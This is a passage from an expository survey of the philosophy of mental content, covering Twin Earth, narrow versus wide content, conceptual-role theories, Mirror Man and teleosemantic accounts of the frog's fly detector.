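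The encyclopedia describes a variation that causes more trouble for Burge. Jane has the patient's mistaken idea of arthritis, but she has learned the French word "arthrite" correctly and doesn't realise that the two words name the same disease. She thinks she has "arthrite" in her knee and "arthritis" in her thigh. If a French doctor offers her a cure for "arthrite", she will take it for her knee and keep looking for a treatment for her thigh. "Jane believes that she has arthritis" seems to report both beliefs, although they lead her to do different things. Brian Loar and others conclude that ordinary belief reports don't capture the content that explains behaviour. So Burge's case shows convincingly that how we report beliefs depends on the community, but it is less convincing about the states we are reporting. Robert Stalnaker and others, however, think that even the content that explains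 Jane's behaviour could be wide.

### The vending machine in Panama

The content of the states of Daniel Dennett's vending machine can also change without any change inside the machine, even though it has no language and doesn't rely on experts. The machine accepts both US quarters and Panamanian quarter-balboas. Accepting a quarter-balboa is a mistake in the United States, but once the machine is moved to Panama, accepting a US quarter is the mistake instead. The machine also accepts certain worthless slugs, which is a mistake in both countries.

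Nothing in the machine's construction supports one way of counting over the other. We could equally well describe it as a detector of discs with a certain weight, size and metal, in which case it was right every time. Dennett considers adding a counter that stands at 1,435,792 after ten years in the United States, and asks whether it would matter if nobody reset the counter for the journey. It probably wouldn't, since the number on a counter doesn't determine which coins the machine ought to accept.

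For Dennett, whether the machine's response counts as correct depends on why the machine is in Panama. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise-holder chose it because it accepts quarter-balboas, the first one it accepts is a correct detection. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, though someone may soon notice that it is useful and start using it for that purpose. The machine was always able to detect quarter-balboas, and also to serve as a doorstop. Choosing it for one of these uses gives us a reason to count some of its responses as errors.

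Dennett applies the same rule to people and defends this with a story about a robot. Suppose you want to sleep until the year 2401, and you build a robot to carry your capsule, find energy and keep out of danger. Since you can't wake up to give it orders, it has to make its own plans, negotiate with other robots and report on its own states. If no artefact has original intentionality, everything this robot "thinks" gets its meaning from your wish to survive. But Richard Dawkins describes organisms, including us, as survival machines that evolved because they preserved their genes. Dennett concludes that if the robot's meanings are derived, so are ours.

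Dennett stresses that natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing, but he thinks it can still favour a trait for one effect and not another. Hearts evolved because they pump blood, not because they make a rhythmic sound. This is all Dennett needs to say what an organ or a brain state is for, and teleosemantics turns the idea into a general theory of content. But selection may not always single out one function. When several accounts of a state's function are equally well supported, Dennett holds that there is no further fact about which is right. This is his main disagreement with Putnam and Burge, who also allow duplicates to differ in content but assume there is a definite answer about what each duplicate means.

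The robot story makes it hard to maintain that artefacts can't have original meaning just because they are artefacts. We could still deny that all meaning is derived by granting the robot original meaning. Fred Dretske told Dennett that an artefact could not have original meaning when first built but might acquire it by learning from its surroundings.

### Do the twins refer to different liquids?

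The second premise depends on what counts as the same liquid. Putnam says that two liquids are the same if they share their important properties, and he admits that importance depends on people's interests. He thinks the important property is normally what a liquid consists of. But he points out that "jade" covers two chemically different minerals, and he accepts that if Earth had contained plenty of both H₂O and XYZ, we would have had two kinds of water. Peter Unger suggests that XYZ might be a kind of water anyway, depending on how we fill in the story.

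Chemistry alone doesn't settle the matter. Weisberg (2006), in *Water is not H2O*, argues that chemists' terms are often context-sensitive too, and that no single chemical kind corresponds to the ordinary word. In an example from Noam Chomsky, a cup of water becomes a cup of tea if you dip a tea bag in it. If the waterworks uses tea leaves as a filter, what comes out of the tap is still water, although a chemist might find no difference between the two liquids. Putnam later rejected the idea, which he had shared with Saul Kripke, that a substance has a hidden nature it could not have lacked. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that he could not then defend his own verdict about Twin Earth.

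Dennett describes a tribe whose word "glug" refers to an explosive gas in the local marshes. All the glug they have encountered was methane. If a visitor shows them acetylene and they call it glug, whether they are mistaken depends on whether "glug" means methane or the wider class of gaseous hydrocarbons, which includes acetylene. Both are natural kinds, so an intention to talk about "the same kind of gas as this" doesn't determine which one they mean. Dennett thinks there is nothing more to find out about what the tribe means, and a defender of the second premise has to explain why Oscar's intentions in 1750 were any more definite.

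The elm case is less open to these doubts, because people on both planets already distinguish the two kinds of tree and the speaker intends to follow their usage.

### What ordinary speakers say

Philosophers long assumed people would say the liquid on Twin Earth isn't water. Tobia, Newman and Knobe, in *Water is and is not H2O*, tested this with stories about water, gold and tigers. In some versions, the thing on Twin Earth looked and behaved just like the familiar kind but had a different inner nature. In others, it also looked different. They recruited 600 people online, gave each one story, and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. Participants chose one of three statements: the thing was a member of the kind, it wasn't, or it was in one sense but in another sense truly wasn't.

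| Kind | Same appearance: member in one sense only | Same appearance: member | Same appearance: not a member | Different appearance: not a member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 68% | 6% | 26% | 69% |
| Tiger | 42% | 21% | 37% | 75% |
| Water | 54% | 21% | 25% | 81% |

Only a quarter of those who read the standard water story gave the answer that philosophers expected. When the liquid also looked different, only 15 per cent said that it was water in one sense but not in another. So even if people readily agree that there is "a sense in which" almost anything is true, that can't explain the whole result.

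In a second experiment, 182 people rated the positive and negative statements separately, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). For things with the familiar appearance, the average rating was 4.73 for the statement that "there's a sense in which" the thing is a member and 4.39 for the statement that in a sense it truly isn't. Both averages were above the midpoint of 4, the second only slightly. Tobia and colleagues also reported in an earlier presentation that the situation in the story affected people's answers, and that they had extended the work to genetically modified organisms and to graduate students at elite universities.

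Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä (2019), in *Reports from Twin Earth*, ran three experiments and likewise found that both appearance and underlying nature matter. But they found that judgments were graded, with people counting a new sample as belonging to the kind more the more it resembled the standard ones. That is closer to saying that XYZ is "sort of" water than that "water" has two senses, so the two groups explain people's hesitation differently.

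These results are direct evidence about how people classify things, but less direct evidence about reference, because whether XYZ is water is a different question from what Oscar's word referred to in 1750. A better test of Putnam's view would be whether people who had called XYZ "water" would admit to a mistake once they learned the chemistry. Chomsky doubts that such judgments matter at all for a science of the mind, and regards them as data about people's everyday ideas.

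If "water" has two senses, Putnam's argument fails for the sense that depends on appearance, because in that sense both twins' words cover both liquids. It could still work for the other sense, and one real case is enough to establish externalism. The surveys are therefore stronger evidence against the claim that everyone shares Putnam's intuition than against externalism itself. A 2009 poll cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy found that even among philosophers, only 51.1 per cent accepted or leaned towards externalism about mental content.

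### Does meaning determine reference?

According to the third premise, a difference in reference makes a difference in meaning. Putnam recognised an exception. When he and his twin each say "I have a headache", "I" refers to different people, but he saw no reason to think their concepts of themselves differ. He also thought that "water" resembles "I" in depending on where the speaker is, so an internalist can ask why the twins' word "water" shouldn't also have one meaning and two references.

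Putnam replied that we wouldn't say this about "elm". If his twin uses "elm" for beeches, we would say that his twin's word means *beech*. A dictionary for travellers to Twin Earth supports his point, because it would have to translate "elm" as "beech" but could leave "I" as it is. But such a dictionary is meant to help people talk about the right trees, so it groups words by reference. It gives us no reason to deny that the twins also share another kind of meaning.

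Chomsky and the philosopher Paul Pietroski go further and deny that word meanings determine reference. In their view, people refer to things by using words on particular occasions, and a word's meaning is something in the speaker's mind that helps them do so. Pietroski thinks of meanings as instructions for fetching and combining concepts. The twins' word "water" could then carry the same instruction on both planets, and the third premise would be false.

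This is a reasonable way to study language, and cases like Chomsky's two cups make it attractive. But it doesn't answer the version of the argument about beliefs. An instruction to fetch a concept, like the wheeled device's instruction to rest unless something touches it, is neither true nor false. If Oscar believes that water quenches thirst, his belief can be true or false, and we still need to know which liquid makes it true or false.

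Two-factor theories offer another option by splitting meaning into two parts. Oscar and his twin would share narrow content, which explains why both reach for a glass when thirsty, but differ in wide content, which determines what makes their beliefs true. Putnam's argument doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that no single thing can both determine reference and be entirely inside the speaker.

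### Words for things that don't exist

Paul Boghossian uses a third planet, Dry Earth, to argue against externalism. Its inhabitants are our duplicates, but the liquid they seem to see in their lakes and coming out of their taps is an illusion. When one of them says that water quenches thirst, her belief can't be about a local liquid, since there isn't one. Yet it is hard to accept that she has no belief, when she reasons and plans just as Oscar does. Perhaps she believes that a clear, drinkable liquid quenches thirst, whatever it is made of. But then an internalist will ask why Oscar, who is just like her inside, doesn't believe the same thing. Segal endorses a version of this argument.

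Dry Earth is supposed to have no water, but a duplicate of a human being would be mostly water. A real mistake is a better example. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning materials gave off a substance called phlogiston. There was no such substance, but the chemists had theories about it and disagreed with one another, so the word "phlogiston" surely had some content.

Putnam has an answer. Someone who teaches a word by pointing presupposes that the samples have something important in common. If they don't, he says, other conditions take over, and superficial features may decide what the word applies to. An externalist can therefore say that "water" has a descriptive content on Dry Earth because nothing there could give it any other. Boghossian might object that the concept of water is simple, while "clear, drinkable liquid" is a compound of other concepts. *Twin Earth, Dry Earth,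 and Knowing the Width of Water* replies that this confuses syntax with semantics, since a concept can lack parts and still apply to exactly the things a compound description applies to.

This makes externalism consistent, but it also means that whether someone's concept is about a chemical kind or about clear liquids in general depends on facts that people may never discover and that make no difference to how she reasons. Anyone who uses the notion of content mainly to explain what people think and do has good reason to side with Segal on this point.

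### Creatures without language

Dogs don't defer to experts, so Putnam's elm case and Burge's arthritis case don't apply to them. The water case is hard to apply too. Oscar's word "water" excludes XYZ because he intends it to cover only what shares the nature of the local samples, and nothing suggests that a dog has such an intention. A dog visiting Twin Earth would drink XYZ as happily as water, and no discovery in chemistry would lead it to regard that as a mistake.

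Some psychologists think an interest in hidden natures doesn't have to come from education. Cain, in *Essentialism, Externalism and Human Nature*, discusses the theory that children are born with a tendency to assume kinds have essences. Cain argues that this theory undermines a common form of externalism, though it might seem to help Putnam. The theory is also about human children, so extending it to dogs would take separate evidence.

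Burge has another example, which doesn't involve language. Sebastian, as Farkas calls him in *Does Twin Earth Rest on a Mistake?*, has a visual state normally caused by small shadows. Occasionally a thin crack that looks the same causes it, and he misperceives the crack as a shadow. Burge would say that in a world where cracks were the normal cause and shadows of that sort never occurred, the same inner state would represent cracks. Farkas notes that the argument doesn't appear to rest on natural-kind terms, and also considers how to resist it.

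A hare could take Sebastian's place, but we would still need a reason to say that the hare's state represents shadows and not thin dark marks in general, which would include the cracks. Burge appeals to what normally causes the state in a creature that has adapted to its surroundings, which makes the hare more like Dennett's vending machine than like Oscar. If hares have always treated shadows and cracks alike and have never been harmed by it, there is little reason to say they are wrong about either.

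## Narrow content and conceptual role

Internalists can accept Putnam's verdict about the word "water" and still hold that Oscar and his twin share a narrow content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this position moderate internalism. Crane and Segal go further and hold that ordinary content is narrow, while Burge and Stalnaker doubt that narrow content has any use.

Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, gives a reason for wanting narrow content. If you and Ned Block each think "I am in danger of being run over", your thoughts are about different people, but they make both of you look at the traffic and jump aside. If Block thinks "Ned Block is in danger of being run over", his thought is about the same person as his "I" thought, but it may not make him jump, because he may believe that he is Napoleon. Narrow content is supposed to match the behaviour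 rather than the reference, so your "I" thought and Block's have the same narrow content, while Block's two thoughts about himself differ in it.

### Fodor's causal argument

Jerry Fodor argued in 1987 that psychology needs narrow content because content has to explain what people do:

1. Mental states cause behaviour in virtue of their content. Oscar goes to the tap because he wants water and believes that the tap will supply it.
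2. A thing's causal powers depend only on what it is like inside, so internal duplicates have the same causal powers.
3. Wide content does not depend only on what is inside, so internal duplicates can differ in wide content.
4. So mental states must have narrow content, and this is the content that explains behaviour.

There are two reasons to believe the second premise. First, Oscar's surroundings can affect what he does only by changing something in him. Second, a fair comparison of causal powers keeps the surroundings the same. An astronaut who lifts 100 kilograms on the Moon isn't necessarily stronger than someone who fails to lift it on Earth. Similarly, Oscar's tap gives him water and his twin's gives him XYZ, but if they changed places, each would get what the other gets now.

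Block supports the argument with a story about a tour bus. Half the passengers come from Earth and half from Twin Earth, and the two groups don't differ in any relevant way in their genes or in what has stimulated their senses. The Earthlings prefer drinking water to drinking petrol, but the Twin Earthlings have no attitude to water, since their word "water" refers to XYZ. A psychologist who counted this as a psychological difference would have to attribute it to a factor that had never altered a protein or a synapse in anyone on the bus. Block compares this to action at a distance. The example gives a good reason not to sort the passengers by wide content when explaining how they behave on the bus, though someone with other purposes might still sort them that way.

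Burge rejects the second premise. He agrees that causes act locally, but denies that we must therefore classify them by their local features. Suppose an organ were physically just like a heart, but its function in its own species was to pump waste. A surgeon might successfully replace a heart with one, yet biologists would have good reason to regard them as different organs, because we usually identify causal powers relative to a normal environment. Burge also argues that working psychologists ignore Fodor's restriction, and cites David Marr's computational theory of vision, although Segal and Frances Egan have disputed his reading of Marr. The heart example is convincing about classification but less so about causal powers, since the surgeon's success depends on the waste pump being able to do exactly what a heart does.

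In 1991 Fodor weakened the premise, accepting that some relations to the outside world affect a thing's causal powers, such as being a planet, while others do not, such as being in a universe where a certain coin once landed heads. He therefore needed a test that would count being a planet but exclude wide content. Fodor's proposal, as Baker (1994) describes it in *Content and Context*, is roughly that a difference between two causes is a difference in causal power only if it has no conceptual connection to the difference between their effects. Oscar's thoughts about water lead him to drill for water, and his twin's thoughts about XYZ lead him to drill for XYZ. The connection between the difference in their thoughts and the difference in their actions follows simply from how we describe thoughts and actions, so Fodor does not count the difference in their thoughts as a difference in causal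 power.

Baker's counterexample involves a quiz show. In English, "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. In another community, the same-sounding word covers only jadeite. Two internal duplicates, one from each community, appear on matching shows, where each is shown a piece of nephrite and says "The stone is jade". The English speaker wins the grand prize and the other contestant wins nothing. Their beliefs differ only in wide content, and no conceptual truth connects a belief's truth conditions with winning a prize.

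This is a serious problem for Fodor's test, but it is less clear that the contestants' beliefs made the difference. A contestant who guessed the same words, with no belief about the stone, would also have won in one studio and lost in the other. The result depended on what the words meant to the people awarding the prize. *Causal powers and conceptual connections* (1992) argues that Fodor interprets the test inconsistently and that no consistent interpretation gives the results he wants. By contrast, *Individualism and the Cross Contexts Test* (1997) defends a refined version of the older test, which compares things in the same surroundings.

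By 1995 Fodor no longer thought that narrow content was important for psychology. *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* (Brook and Stainton, 1997) argues that he underrated it, because the contents of our thoughts seem to stay the same whatever our causal surroundings. Burge would question how reliable this impression is. If Oscar moved to Twin Earth and stayed for years, his "water" thoughts would probably come to be about XYZ without his noticing any change. Burge accepts that Oscar would know what he was thinking at each stage, but denies that this requires being able to tell whether the content had changed.

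### Pierre and London

Another argument for narrow content starts from rationality. Saul Kripke described a Frenchman, Pierre, who hears about London as a child and forms a belief he expresses as "Londres est jolie". He later moves to an unattractive part of London and learns English from the people around him, without translating from French. He sincerely says "London is not pretty" and never realises that this is the city he used to call "Londres".

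If people believe what they sincerely assent to, and correct translation preserves truth, Pierre believes that London is pretty and also believes that London is not pretty. The handout *Kripke's puzzle about belief* adds the principle that someone who doesn't assent to a sentence doesn't believe what it expresses. Pierre does not assent to "London is pretty", so we now have to say both that he believes London is pretty and that he doesn't. Our description of Pierre is then contradictory, not just his beliefs.

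Pierre has not reasoned badly, since he could be an excellent logician and still not discover the conflict without learning more geography. Kripke offered no solution, but a defender of narrow content can say that Pierre's two beliefs about the city's beauty have different narrow contents, so he has not accepted and rejected the same narrow content. This difference also explains why he might save up for a holiday in "Londres" while trying to leave London.

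Stalnaker agrees that we have to distinguish the world according to Pierre from the propositions that our sentences about him express. But he sees no reason why that world should be independent of Pierre's surroundings. This seems right, because the example compares two of one person's beliefs. It shows that content must be finer-grained than reference, but not that an internal duplicate of Pierre, brought up somewhere else, would share either of those finer contents.

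### The symbol for "and"

Block's candidate for narrow content is conceptual role, which includes only those causes and effects of a representation that matter to reasoning and decision. Block compares it to the culinary role of herring, which leaves out effects irrelevant to its use in meals, such as any amusement herring may give penguins. Similarly, your words may have the same conceptual roles as Block's even if you take longer than he does to draw a conclusion.

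Block assumes that thoughts have parts that can recur in other thoughts, as words recur in sentences. Suppose there is a symbol in someone's head, written here as *, that joins two such inner sentences:

- If she believes P and believes Q, she tends to come to believe P\*Q.
- If she believes P\*Q, she tends to come to believe P.
- If she believes P\*Q, she tends to come to believe Q.

The natural interpretation of \* is "and". We can also work out its truth table if we assume that these inferences never lead from truth to falsehood. P\*Q must be true when P and Q are both true, because she can infer it from them. It must be false when either is false, because she can infer each of them from it. These two conditions cover every case, and "and" is the only connective that satisfies them.

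The assumption is not trivial, because people make mistakes, and a list of the inferences someone tends to make doesn't identify the correct ones. Many logicians would also reverse the order of explanation, taking the truth table as the meaning of "and" and using it to judge the rules. But the assumption doesn't involve the person's surroundings, so if Oscar and his twin both reason correctly with *, the symbol means "and" on both planets, whatever P and Q are about.

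Inferences left only one candidate interpretation for "and", but they leave more than one for "water". Oscar infers from "this is water" that the stuff is a liquid, that it will quench his thirst and that it fills the lakes. If we assume again that his inferences lead from truth to truth, H₂O fits on Earth, but XYZ fits on Twin Earth. We can't rule out XYZ by appealing to the meaning of "lake", because his twin's lakes contain XYZ, and the words "lake" and "liquid" need interpreting too. There are as many candidates as there are suitable environments, which is the difficulty that Newman raised for structure in general.

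Block therefore adopts a two-factor theory, in which conceptual role is the narrow factor and a second factor relates words and thoughts to things in the world.

The division also answers Fodor's objection to the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, who had explained meanings as procedures. Fodor argued that if the meaning of "Did Napoleon win at Waterloo?" were an instruction to look for a certain sentence in a certain library book, the question would be about a book and not about Napoleon. Block replies that the procedure belongs to the question's narrow meaning, which was not meant to determine what the question is about.

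But Block thinks the two factors are not independent, because a word's role determines what kind of outside fact fixes its reference. He takes an example from Kripke, in which Moses turns out to have been an Egyptian fig merchant who spread false stories about himself. Most of us would conclude that Moses didn't do what the Bible says, rather than that there was no Moses. Our readiness to conclude this is in our heads and is part of how we use names. It makes a name refer to the person our use of it goes back to, even if that person doesn't fit our description, and who that person is depends on history. This account of names is attractive, but it relies on speakers who can consider such stories. A hare or the wheeled device couldn't do this, so something else would have to determine which outside facts fix what their states refer to.

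### Short arms and long arms

Block's conceptual roles stop at about the skin. Gilbert Harman prefers roles that extend into the world. For him, a concept is the concept of red partly because it is used in perceiving red objects, and a concept is the concept of danger partly because of its effect on action. Block calls these roles *long-armed* and his own *short-armed*. Replacing the wheeled device's light sensor with a temperature sensor would change its long-armed roles but not its short-armed roles, which are measured from the socket inwards. Harman therefore needs neither a second factor nor narrow content.

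Block doubts that Harman can manage with one factor. Suppose someone from Earth lands in a sea of XYZ on Twin Earth and radios home, "Surrounded by water". At that moment, perception and action connect the traveller's word "water" with XYZ, so the message ought to be true. Harman agrees with Putnam that it is false, and explains this by counting only the word's connections in its normal context. To explain how Putnam can refer to elms, he includes the word's role in the minds of experts. To explain how someone can refer to Aristotle after overhearing a conversation, he might have to include a chain of speakers going back to ancient Greece. Block concludes that the outer part of Harman's long arm may just be a theory of reference. Separating it from the part inside the skin gives Block's two factors, and the disagreement is only about words.

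As a comparison of two complete theories of meaning, this is persuasive. But the difference is more than verbal for someone who claims that meaning consists in consequences. If those consequences are long-arm roles, the claim may well be true, but it is a form of externalism. Restricting it to short-arm roles makes it compatible with internalism but leaves reference unexplained. Block's boundary for short-arm roles is also rather arbitrary, since he allows that a role might end at the outputs of the motor cortex instead of at bodily movements, so that a disembodied brain could have thoughts.

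### A mapping from environments to contents

Stephen White and Fodor offered another account of narrow content in the 1980s. They defined it as the function that takes each environment to the wide content a state would have there. On Earth, Oscar's inner state is a belief about H₂O, but on Twin Earth the same state would be a belief about XYZ.

| Where the belief was acquired | Wide content |
|---|---|
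| Earth | H₂O quenches thirst |
| Twin Earth | XYZ quenches thirst |

The environment here has to include the thinker's past surroundings. If a spaceship took Oscar to Twin Earth this afternoon, his "water" thoughts this evening would still be about H₂O, and he would probably mistake the local liquid for it.

The word "I" works in a similar way, and its rule is that it refers to whoever is speaking. Nobody can state the equivalent rule for Oscar's "water", and Fodor admitted that narrow contents seem to be ineffable. To express one, we would need a sentence with the same narrow content and no wide content, but English sentences have wide contents. A description such as "the clear liquid that fills the lakes around here" doesn't help, because we can invent twin planets for "liquid" and "lake" too.

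Valerie Walker and Stephen Stich suggested adding brackets to English. To say that someone has a belief with the narrow content [water is wet] would mean that her brain state either has the wide content that water is wet or is physically identical to a state that does. But this notation groups together beliefs that narrow content was meant to keep apart. Oscar's belief that water is wet and an expert chemist's would have the same narrow content, and so would any two of Pierre's beliefs that shared a wide content.

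The complaint about ineffability seems less serious than it first sounds, because we can describe a function by listing its value for one environment after another, as the table does, even if we never finish. A bigger worry is that any pairing of environments with wide contents is a function, including pairings that no brain could carry out. To say which function is Oscar's, we have to say something about how his head works, which brings us back to conceptual role.

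### Does every new belief change every meaning?

Suppose you infer "dangerous" from "tiger" and Block does not. If every inference contributes to a word's role, the two of you mean different things by "tiger", so you are not disagreeing about tigers. When Block later learns that tigers are dangerous, the meaning of his word changes, and so do the meanings of the words he connects with it. The problem of *holism* is that any change in what someone believes would then also change what their words mean.

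An obvious remedy is to count only the inferences that belong to a word's meaning, such as the one from "cat" to "animal", and ignore those that depend on further facts, such as the fact that cats purr. Block points out that "cat" and "dog" would then have the same role. Adding that a cat is not a dog would separate the two words within one person's vocabulary, but we still couldn't tell which of her words corresponds to somebody else's "cat".

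Hartry Field proposed an exact definition in which two sentences have the same role for a person if the person assigns them the same probability conditional on any other sentence. This resembles the equivalence test for machine states, but it is far from how people think. Harman calculated that a reasoner who worked this way would need about a billion conditional probabilities to handle thirty pieces of evidence.

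Block would rather measure how similar two meanings are along many dimensions than ask whether they are the same or different. He compares this to how decision theorists replaced belief and disbelief with degrees of belief. But degrees of belief have a scale and rules for combining them, and Block admits that he has no comparable proposal for roles. It is also hard to see where the measuring would start. To compare your "tiger" with someone else's, we have to know which of their words corresponds to your "dangerous", and that is also a question about similarity of meaning.

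Holism causes much less trouble for comparisons within a single system. Adding a horn to the wheeled device, for example, doesn't change which of its stored levels differ in meaning. So a defender of functional consequence can accept holism if they claim only to say which of a system's states differ in meaning. Holism is still an obstacle to claiming that two people, or two hares, share a meaning.

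### Narrow content and truth

Suppose that Lake Superior is full of XYZ, and that Oscar and his twin each think "Lake Superior is full of water". The twin's thought is true and Oscar's is false, although the two thoughts have the same narrow content. On the mapping view, a narrow content is neither true nor false until we specify an environment. The same goes for Block's conceptual roles, and he considers whether they deserve to be called content. Fodor had accused him of a "fallacy of subtraction", which is to assume that meaning minus its relation to the world must still be a kind of meaning. If we subtract colour from redness, we don't get colourless redness. Block answers that he needs narrow meaning only as an aspect or determinant of meaning, and that whether to call it "content" is a matter of terminology.

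That is a fair defence of Block's theory, because his second factor supplies the truth conditions. It doesn't help an internalist who wants to explain error without going outside the system. For that purpose, a proposal based on Stalnaker's work is more promising. Imagine Oscar looking at a beaker and thinking "that beaker contains water", in three possible situations:

| Liquid his "water" thoughts come from | Liquid in the beaker | His thought |
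|---|---|---|
| XYZ | XYZ | true |
| H₂O | H₂O | true |
| H₂O | sulphuric acid | false |

In each row, the thought is true if the beaker holds the liquid that Oscar's "water" thoughts come from. This condition is called the *diagonal proposition* because it appears along the diagonal of a larger table, which shows whether the thought he has in each situation is true in every situation. Oscar can grasp it without knowing any chemistry. His twin's thought has the same condition, and both thoughts can be false.

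It is hard to decide which situations belong in the table. Block and Stalnaker argued in 1999 that the likely answers all fail. If we include every situation in which Oscar's head contains the same inner sentence, that sentence will mean that dogs have fur in some of them. If we require the sentence to have the same wide content, we exclude Twin Earth. If we require it to have the same narrow content, we assume what we wanted to explain. Requiring the same conceptual role seems to avoid this assumption, since Block defines roles by causes and effects, but we would then have to say how much of the role must stay the same, which is the problem of holism again.

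David Chalmers avoids the table by asking what a thinker should conclude about her own world. If you learned that the liquid in the lakes had always been XYZ, you would conclude that water is XYZ, not that the lakes contain no water. So the narrow content of your thought that the lakes contain water allows for water being either H2O or XYZ. It is not clear how this applies to animals that can't consider such hypotheses. Daniel Dennett had earlier proposed that the world according to a creature is the kind of world that would suit it best, which applies to cats and dogs as easily as to people. But a baby that pulls its hand away from a flame is well suited to a world where heat does damage, though it may not believe that heat does damage. Dennett's method also yields a creature's whole outlook, not the content of any one state.

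### Mirror Man

Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne's 2018 book *Narrow content* is the most sustained attack on narrow content, and calls the search for a useful kind "a forlorn hope". They accept that we can assign contents so that duplicates always share them, for example by giving every thought the same content (Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne, 2020, *Précis of narrow content*). The dispute is about whether such an assignment can be useful, and they require at a minimum that a thought's content, together with its circumstances, determine whether the thought is true.

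Suppose two duplicates sit in identical offices, each thinking "I am in room 250", and only one of them is right. Their thoughts have the same narrow content and occur in the same world, so the circumstances that determine whether a thought is true must include who is thinking it. They must also include the time. In the example of Loop Lady, her inner life repeats endlessly, and a thought that is true in one cycle can be false in the next.

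Mirror Man has a brain whose left and right halves are mirror images. On his left is the philosopher Kit Fine, and on his right is a perfect waxwork of him. With each half of his brain, Mirror Man thinks "Kit is human". The two thoughts play matching roles in his mental life, so they must have the same narrow content. They also have the same thinker and occur at the same time, yet one is true and the other false.

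We could add the individual thought to the list of circumstances. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne object that this makes the requirement too easy to satisfy, since even an assignment that gave all thoughts the same content would pass. In a review of their book, Chalmers (2018) replies that a view can have worse problems than being guaranteed to avoid counterexamples, but he admits that combined thoughts, such as "this Kit is human and that one isn't", are hard to handle.

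His main reply is that the argument depends little on where the boundary of the head lies. A symmetrical thinker in a symmetrical galaxy might see two matching people and think of each, "Kit is being observed", when somebody outside the galaxy is observing only one of them. By the same reasoning, the content of these thoughts would have to depend on something outside the galaxy, which is hard to believe when both people are inside it. Chalmers concludes that content depends on particular individuals and not just on general qualities. Those individuals could be inside the thinker. The content of one thought might be "the cause of *this* experience is human", where the experience is Mirror Man's own. A duplicate would have a different experience, so its thought would have a different content, but the difference would not come from the environment.

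Chalmers says that he is not neutral, since the book criticises his own theory. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne call contents of this kind "quasi-narrow" and doubt that they place any interesting limits on a theory. Other philosophers disagree about how much Mirror Man shows. Jerzak (2020), in a review of the book, calls him "a formidable stumbling-block" for internalists, while *Reflections on Mirror Man* (2021) distinguishes five interpretations of the case and argues that none refutes internalism. Byrne (2020), in *Comment on Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne, Narrow Content*, thinks that a more traditional framework would strengthen the argument against internalism.

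Mirror Man is a problem for internalism defined in terms of duplicates, if the contents that duplicates share have to determine what is true. He is less of a problem for the equivalence test. If the thought on his left would make him hold out his left hand, and the thought on his right would make him hold out his right, the two thoughts have different consequences, and we can tell them apart without looking at Kit or the waxwork. This works because the test treats the two hands as different outputs, however alike they are.

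Telling the thoughts apart does not determine what either is about, and Chalmers's proposal needs more detail here too. The waxwork, the light it reflects and the image on Mirror Man's retina all help to cause his experience, so a content that refers to "the cause of this experience" still needs something to select one of them.

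## Biological function and the frog's fly detector

Teleosemantics chooses among the causes of a perceptual state by asking what the state is for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, defenders of teleosemantics usually hold that the function of an organ or brain state is whatever natural selection, or some similar process, selected it for. So a heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* says this explains how a representation can be wrong, since something with a function can fail to perform it.

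Teleosemantics explains meaning by consequences, yet it is a form of externalism. Suppose frogs in two ponds snap at small dark specks. In one pond the specks have always been flies, which feed the frogs. In the other they have always been parasites that attack frogspawn, so swallowing them protects the frogs' eggs but does not nourish the frogs. Frogs from the two ponds could be internal duplicates that would snap at exactly the same things. But snapping became common in one pond because it caught food and in the other because it removed parasites. On a teleosemantic theory, the same inner signal can mean "food" in one frog and "parasite" in its duplicate, because its content is fixed by the consequences snapping had for each frog's ancestors.

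### What excites the frog's optic nerve

The standard example comes from an experiment that Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) reported in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*. They recorded the activity of single fibres in the frog's optic nerve. They kept each frog still on a cork platform, with one eye facing the inside of a grey metal hemisphere, and used magnets to move small objects across the hemisphere's inner surface. Earlier physiologists had mostly tested the eye with spots of light. Lettvin and his colleagues suspected that the eye was already picking out patterns that mattered to a frog, and that spots of light would never reveal this.

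They found four main kinds of fibre, all nearly unaffected by the scene's brightness. One kind responded to sharp edges, one to moving edges and one to dimming. The fourth kind, which they called net convexity detectors, responded to small dark objects with a curved or pointed outline. A dark square slightly wider than the area such a fibre covered produced a good response if it entered corner first, but none if it entered edge first. If a small object entered the area and stopped, the fibre kept firing until a tenth of a second of darkness silenced it.

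In their favourite demonstration, they waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the frog, and the fibre did not respond. When they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, it responded strongly. When they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together, the response disappeared.

Lettvin and colleagues admitted that they were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". That name describes what a hungry frog needs, whereas "convexity detector" describes the visible pattern that excites the fibre, and philosophers have argued about the choice ever since. The recordings couldn't settle it, because they showed what excited the fibres but were made while the frogs weren't hunting. The link between the fibres and the tongue was therefore inferred from how frogs behave in general. A frog will leap at almost anything insect-sized that moves like an insect, and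 it will starve if the food around it doesn't move.

Jörg-Peter Ewert later traced more of this link in toads. He put a toad in a glass container, moved dark cardboard strips around it and counted how often it turned to follow them. A strip moving lengthwise, like a worm, made the toad hunt. The same strip standing upright and moving sideways had little effect, and large squares made the toad duck or move away. The firing of certain cells in the optic tectum, the main visual centre of a toad's brain, roughly matched the toad's hunting response to these shapes. When Ewert stimulated the tectum electrically, toads turned and snapped at places with no prey there. When he damaged a neighbouring region that normally inhibits the tectum, they tried to catch nearly anything that moved, including shapes that healthy toads avoid.

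So we know a good deal about what excites these cells and what they do. Allen, in *A Tale of Two Froggies*, compares the philosophers' frog to an animal in a fairy tale, and its story is usually that somebody flicks a lead pellet past it and it snaps. Whether it has made a mistake depends on what the signal means:

| What the frog snaps at | If it means "small dark moving thing" | If it means "food" | If it means "fly" |
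|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | right | right | right |
| A bit of dangled meat | right | right | wrong |
| A lead pellet | right | wrong | wrong |

Lettvin and colleagues wrote that dangled meat fools a frog. This description fits if the frog's signal means "fly" or "live insect", but not if it means "food", because a frog that takes the meat has then correctly detected an unusual kind of food.

### Millikan's consumers

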